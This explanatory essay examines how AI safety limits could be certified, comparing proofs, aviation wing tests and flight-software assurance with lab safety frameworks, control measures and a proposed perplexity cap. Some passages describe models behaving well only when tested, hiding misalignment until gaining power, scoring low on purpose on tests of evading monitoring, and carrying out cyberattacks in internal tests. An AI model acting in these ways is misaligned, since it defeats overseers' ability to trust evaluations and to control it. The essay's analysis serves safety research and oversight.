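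Andrew Dickson objected that such a proof is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses. A proof about a computer program can start from the exact rules of the programming language, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, one would need rules that predict its effects on human bodies. Dickson also argued that measuring the world precisely enough to apply such rules would be very hard.

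Supporters of provable safety reply that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have reliable models of fluids, materials and circuits. But knowing the laws does not mean scientists can compute their consequences. They can't work out from particle physics alone how water freezes under pressure, for example, and they rely on experiments to decide which approximations to use. A proof based on those approximations would inherit any errors in them.

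The supporters' stronger reply is that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, which is how CSER answered the undecidability results. Supporters also expected AI to make proofs much easier to write, and AI systems have since become very good at writing them. An untrusted AI could submit a program with a proof that the program is safe, and a small trusted checker could reject the program if the proof failed.

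Even if proofs are easy to produce, someone still has to decide what to prove. A programmer can specify that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to specify that a program will never harm any other system, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet. The specification would have to describe every system that the program might affect, including flaws that nobody has discovered.

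Some supporters therefore aim only to protect infrastructure, rather than prove that an advanced AI will always behave safely. They would prove, for example, that cryptographic keys can't leak or that hardware enforces limits on how much computing power an AI can use. These properties are much easier to specify. But the proofs would cover only the protected infrastructure, so they would not constrain an AI that obtained other hardware.

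## What justifies extrapolation when a system is certified?

Without a proof, anyone who certifies a system has to extrapolate from tests. Engineers have always done this. They don't fly a new airliner through every storm it may meet, yet airliners are very safe. Whether AI developers can certify limits in the same way depends on what supports the engineers' extrapolation.

### One broken wing

The limit load for a large airliner is the largest load that designers expect in service, typically 2.5 times the aircraft's weight in a manoeuvre. The rules require the structure to carry 1.5 times the limit load, in this case 3.75 times the weight, for at least three seconds without failing.

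In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 154% of the limit load. When Airbus did the same with an A380 in 2006, a wing broke at about 145%. Airbus used the measurements to correct its computer model of the structure and added about 30 kg of reinforcement. Regulators accepted its calculation that the stronger wing would hold at 150%, and Airbus did not build and break another wing to confirm it.

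There was good reason to trust the model of the wing. It predicts how far the metal stretches at each point under each load, and gauges all over the structure had measured the stretching as the load rose, so a bad model's errors would have shown up long before the wing broke. American rules let a manufacturer rely on analysis alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable.

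Engineers also know the range of conditions in which an aircraft will fly. Airlines must obey limits on speed and weight, and decades of flight records show how strong gusts can be. The 50% margin then allows for weaker batches of metal, imperfect workmanship and loads slightly above the expected maximum. But the margin is useful only because the stress in a wing rises with the load in a known way. If a wing could become ten times weaker between one load and the next, a 50% margin would guarantee little. The physical model thus has the same role as the proved Lipschitz constant in the 16 tests on a square.

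The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how such an inference can fail. Its maker tested a cabin for metal fatigue through many thousands of simulated flights, but in 1954 two Comets broke up after about 1,300 and 900 real ones. Investigators found that an earlier high-pressure strength test had made the metal around the test cabin's openings more resistant to fatigue than the same metal in the cabins in service.

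### What knowledge of the design adds

Software has no equivalent of the 50% margin, because changing one character can change everything a program does. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how engineers certify flight software anyway. The required failure rate, about 10⁻⁹ per hour, comes from a rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the whole operational life of an aircraft type, which is 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each. Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing alone cannot feasibly demonstrate such a low rate.

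Their calculation was for an observer who knows only the test results. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if engineers are 95% confident, after examining the design, that the software contains no faults, then n hours without failure justify expecting another 10n failure-free hours.

If the engineers are 95% sure that the software has no fault, there is a 5% chance that it has one that causes failures at some unknown rate. If the rate is high, n hours of testing would probably have revealed it, and if it is very low, the software will probably survive the next 10n hours too. The worst case is in between, at about one failure in 4n hours, and even then the chance of 10n more hours without failure is 96.4%. For the observer who knows nothing, that chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%. With no testing at all, the engineers' figure would already have been at least 95%, so nearly all their confidence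 comes from examining the design.

Certifiers can also proceed in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a new system that needs to run for only 10⁵ hours in its first year, because few copies exist. With the same prior confidence, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough for that year, and a year without failures then supports a longer and wider deployment. They accept Philip Koopman's objection that this exposes the earliest users to more risk. The staged approach also assumes that the future will be like the past, so engineers have to check separately for effects that build up over time, such as memory that slowly fills.

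The engineers reach their 95% by tracing the design to its requirements. They must show that the specifications meet the requirements, that the code meets the specifications, and that any code not based on the requirements does no unacceptable harm. They present this in an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports small claims, which in turn support larger ones. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case.

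For the agent with the subtask list, the code that rejects a fifty-first entry could go through this process, but the language model could not, because training produced its weights and nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand current AI well enough for this, so they recommend surrounding the AI with simpler components that check its behaviour while it runs. Conventional methods can then certify those components, at least where the components do not need AI to perceive the world.

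### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that neither better tests nor better understanding could ever justify confidence in how an AI system will behave beyond its tests. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 essay in Scientific American, he compares a language model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to do so only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both would give the same results on any test before that moment. Infinitely many such alternatives fit any finite set of test results, and researchers can only simulate the situations that matter most, since they cannot safely give a model real power. Arvan concludes that safety testing gives at best an illusion of alignment.

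Midnight on 1 January 2026 has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later date. It is correct as a claim about behaviour, and it has the same form as the proof that no finite record shows whether an agent's list is bounded.

Arvan also applies this argument to interpretability research, where it proves less than he says. A proof from the weights covers every input, including one that mentions a future date, so a proof that an activation stays below 100 rules out its reaching 200 next year. The argument does apply to the names researchers give to what they find, which is why probes are difficult to validate. If researchers call a pattern of activations "honesty" because it matched honest answers in 10,000 texts, "honesty until it has power" matches those texts equally well.

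### Does this rule out all induction?

The record of a bridge that has stood for 50 years fits the hypothesis that it will fall next Tuesday as well as the hypothesis that it will keep standing. If equal fit made two hypotheses equally credible, nobody could trust a bridge, a medicine or an aircraft wing.

Nelson Goodman used an invented colour, "grue", to show that the same observations can support conflicting predictions, as *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) explains. An object is grue if it is green and first observed before some future time, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, yet everyone expects emeralds first observed after that time to be green. Philosophers disagree about what justifies this expectation, but they do not conclude that mineralogists should stop generalising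 from samples.

Arvan's remedy depends on induction too. He recommends managing AI as societies manage people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. The evidence that deterrence works is a finite record of how agents have responded to it, and that record also fits the hypothesis that an AI will respond to deterrence until it gains power.

Counting the rivals does not show that a misaligned one is likely. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which replies to other counting arguments, describes a small network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems, and the number of ways to answer them all has more than 430 million digits. Almost all the ways that fit the 992 training problems get most of the others wrong. If training picked one of these at random, the network would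 fail on new problems. It did well on them, so training must favour some functions very strongly. This is good evidence against expecting a random rival, but it does not show which functions training favours when the task is honesty.

Arvan therefore needs a reason to distrust induction about AI in particular, and there are several. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites W. V. Quine's answer to Goodman, that evolution shaped human senses to notice the similarities that are useful for prediction, which is why people project "green" and not "grue". Evolution did not shape networks this way, so a network may treat two inputs as alike when they look quite different to people, or the reverse. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore behave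 differently on new inputs.

Engineers know enough about steel to rule out any physical mechanism that would make a beam hold during inspections and fail between them. Language models, however, already represent dates, roles and signs of testing, and many notice when they are being evaluated, so it is plausible that a model behaves well only when tested. Training makes this more plausible, because developers adjust a model until it does well on examples that resemble the tests.

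Aircraft and AI tests also differ in how much of the range of use they cover. Boeing tested the 777 beyond any load it should meet. Developers use simulations to test how a model behaves with power over important systems, so the model has less real power in the tests than it is expected to have in use, and developers have to extrapolate beyond the tested range.

These reasons are matters of degree. Better simulations would narrow the gap between tests and use, and a tested theory of how training data shapes a network would provide some of the support for extrapolation that stress analysis provides for wings. Arvan's argument gives no reason to think either is impossible, but it is a fair objection to treating clean test results as enough without such simulations and theory.

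### Margins measured in computing power

AI developers' safety frameworks are company policies that link tests of dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The early ones directly imitated engineering margins. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic aimed to set its warning tests about sixfold below the dangerous level. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

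Suppose a model trained with 1 unit of effective compute stays just under the warning level. If the dangerous ability takes six times as much compute as the warning sign, it requires at least 6 units. The next test comes at 4 units, so the developer should see the warning sign before the dangerous ability appears. Compute corresponds to the load here, but developers need evidence of how ability increases with compute.

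Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that the logarithm of a model's accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law as its training budget grows. For example, if quadrupling the budget halves the logarithm, a model that scores 45% would score 67% with four times the budget and 82% with sixteen times. Their formula extrapolated better than earlier methods, but it assumes a fixed ratio of training text to model size, and it concerns ordinary benchmarks rather than abilities such as breaking into a secure network. Forecasts of rare behaviour have similar limits.

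Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, a sixfold margin in compute may provide no protection.

### When a test cannot rule a capability out

A low score on a test for a dangerous ability may mean only that the testers did not find the right prompt. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took precautions before they had proof that their models had such abilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help someone make weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability without definitive evidence that it did. Google DeepMind's framework uses alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. When Gemini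 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert threshold, the company released it with added safeguards.

This means the developer must show that the safeguards would be adequate if an ability were present, rather than confirm that it is absent. The claim that the safeguards would be adequate needs its own evidence, and it gets harder to support as the assumed ability increases.

Anthropic now handles the question with a broader argument. It lists version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, as the current one. In its August report, Anthropic argues for a chain of claims about risk, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour without anyone knowing, partly because of experience with earlier Anthropic models. It then claims that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe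 if such misalignment does exist.

The appeal to earlier models is an inductive argument, which is reasonable if new models resemble old ones. But its wording suggests that it falls far short of aviation standards. If "very unlikely" meant 1% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance that both the claim of alignment and the safeguards fail would be 0.4%. Like aviation authorities, the company revises its estimates after incidents. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised its estimate of one risk from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents, including one in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

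OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Because of that possibility, the company strengthened its safeguards and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

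OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes controls at each stage from research to release. Training runs on the most capable models have no live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These controls limit the damage a model can do without anyone having to establish its capabilities, which is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

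Expectations that controls will work also have to be extrapolated from tests. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors most uses, including every internal use that involves tools.

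A safety case would have to connect all this evidence. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) considers arguments that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it has no harmful goals. It advises against relying mainly on the argument about goals, which assumes that the model will stay aligned throughout deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

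### Perplexity as a limit

The limits on AI ability that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 require a way to measure how close a model is to them. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a measure.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its loss is about 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8, so its uncertainty is roughly that of a choice between 2.8 equally likely options each time. Pachocki describes training as building a compressor, which is equivalent because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits software needs to store it.

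OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Under the plan proposed by Pachocki, the chief scientist, labs would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

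A limit on a model's loss on a fixed file is much easier to verify than a cap on ability. The loss is a finite calculation, so a lab can confirm that it is not below 0.76. The measure also needs no new exam questions as models improve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. All the uncertainty is in inferring a model's ability from its perplexity.

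### A floor under one quantity and no ceiling on the other

Perplexity cannot fall below 1, the value a model would get by giving every correct token a probability of 100%. On new text the floor is higher, because some tokens are unpredictable. If a text recorded fair coin tosses, no model's expected perplexity could be below 2. The expected loss is the text's own unpredictability plus a penalty for the model's errors, and only the penalty can shrink. Nobody knows what this floor is for OpenAI's code.

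Ability has no known ceiling, but a lower bound on a model's loss could still set an upper bound on its ability. Suppose ability depended only on loss and rose as loss fell. A model with a loss of at least 0.76 could then be no more capable than a model with a loss of exactly 0.76, even if ability grew without limit as loss approached its floor.

The size of a safety margin would still depend on the unknown floor of the loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that ability equals 1 divided by the distance between the loss and its floor. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.74 then raises ability by 8% if the floor is 0.50, but doubles it if the floor is 0.72. Airbus could convert a margin in load into a margin in stress, but nobody has an equivalent formula for converting a margin in loss into a margin in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer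 Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Capability does not depend only on loss. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's index of capability. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, lists these figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
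| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the progress came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason at length.

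A limit on loss therefore leaves another way to increase capability, and nobody knows how much it can add. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among openly released reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds elsewhere, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed models, especially once a cap pushes labs toward other methods.

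Kaplan objects that labs that cannot improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He also objects that developers can change their measured perplexity through their choice of training methods and test format. The limit sets a minimum perplexity, so a lab complies by predicting the test text badly enough. For example, it could leave some code out of pretraining and teach the same skills later. Each lab also measures its loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to one of 0.76 at Anthropic, and only the trends are comparable, as oaoage reports.

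Some of these problems affect Pachocki's proposal less than they would affect a permanent cap, because it only asks labs to stop until their monitoring is good enough. He also suggested basing the limits on measurements besides loss. But if labs used loss alone, they would have to assume that monitoring that works on one model works on every other model with the same loss. GPT-4o and o3 make that doubtful, since o3 reasons at length before it answers and can do much that GPT-4o cannot.

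Kaplan would track several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief adds that he raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the labs, whereas neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. Aviation also limits several quantities at once, since an aircraft within its weight limit can still break up if it flies too fast. Pilots can trust the instruments that measure speed and weight, but there is no equally reliable way to measure a model's ability to evade monitoring, because a model that is good at it may score low on a test of that ability.
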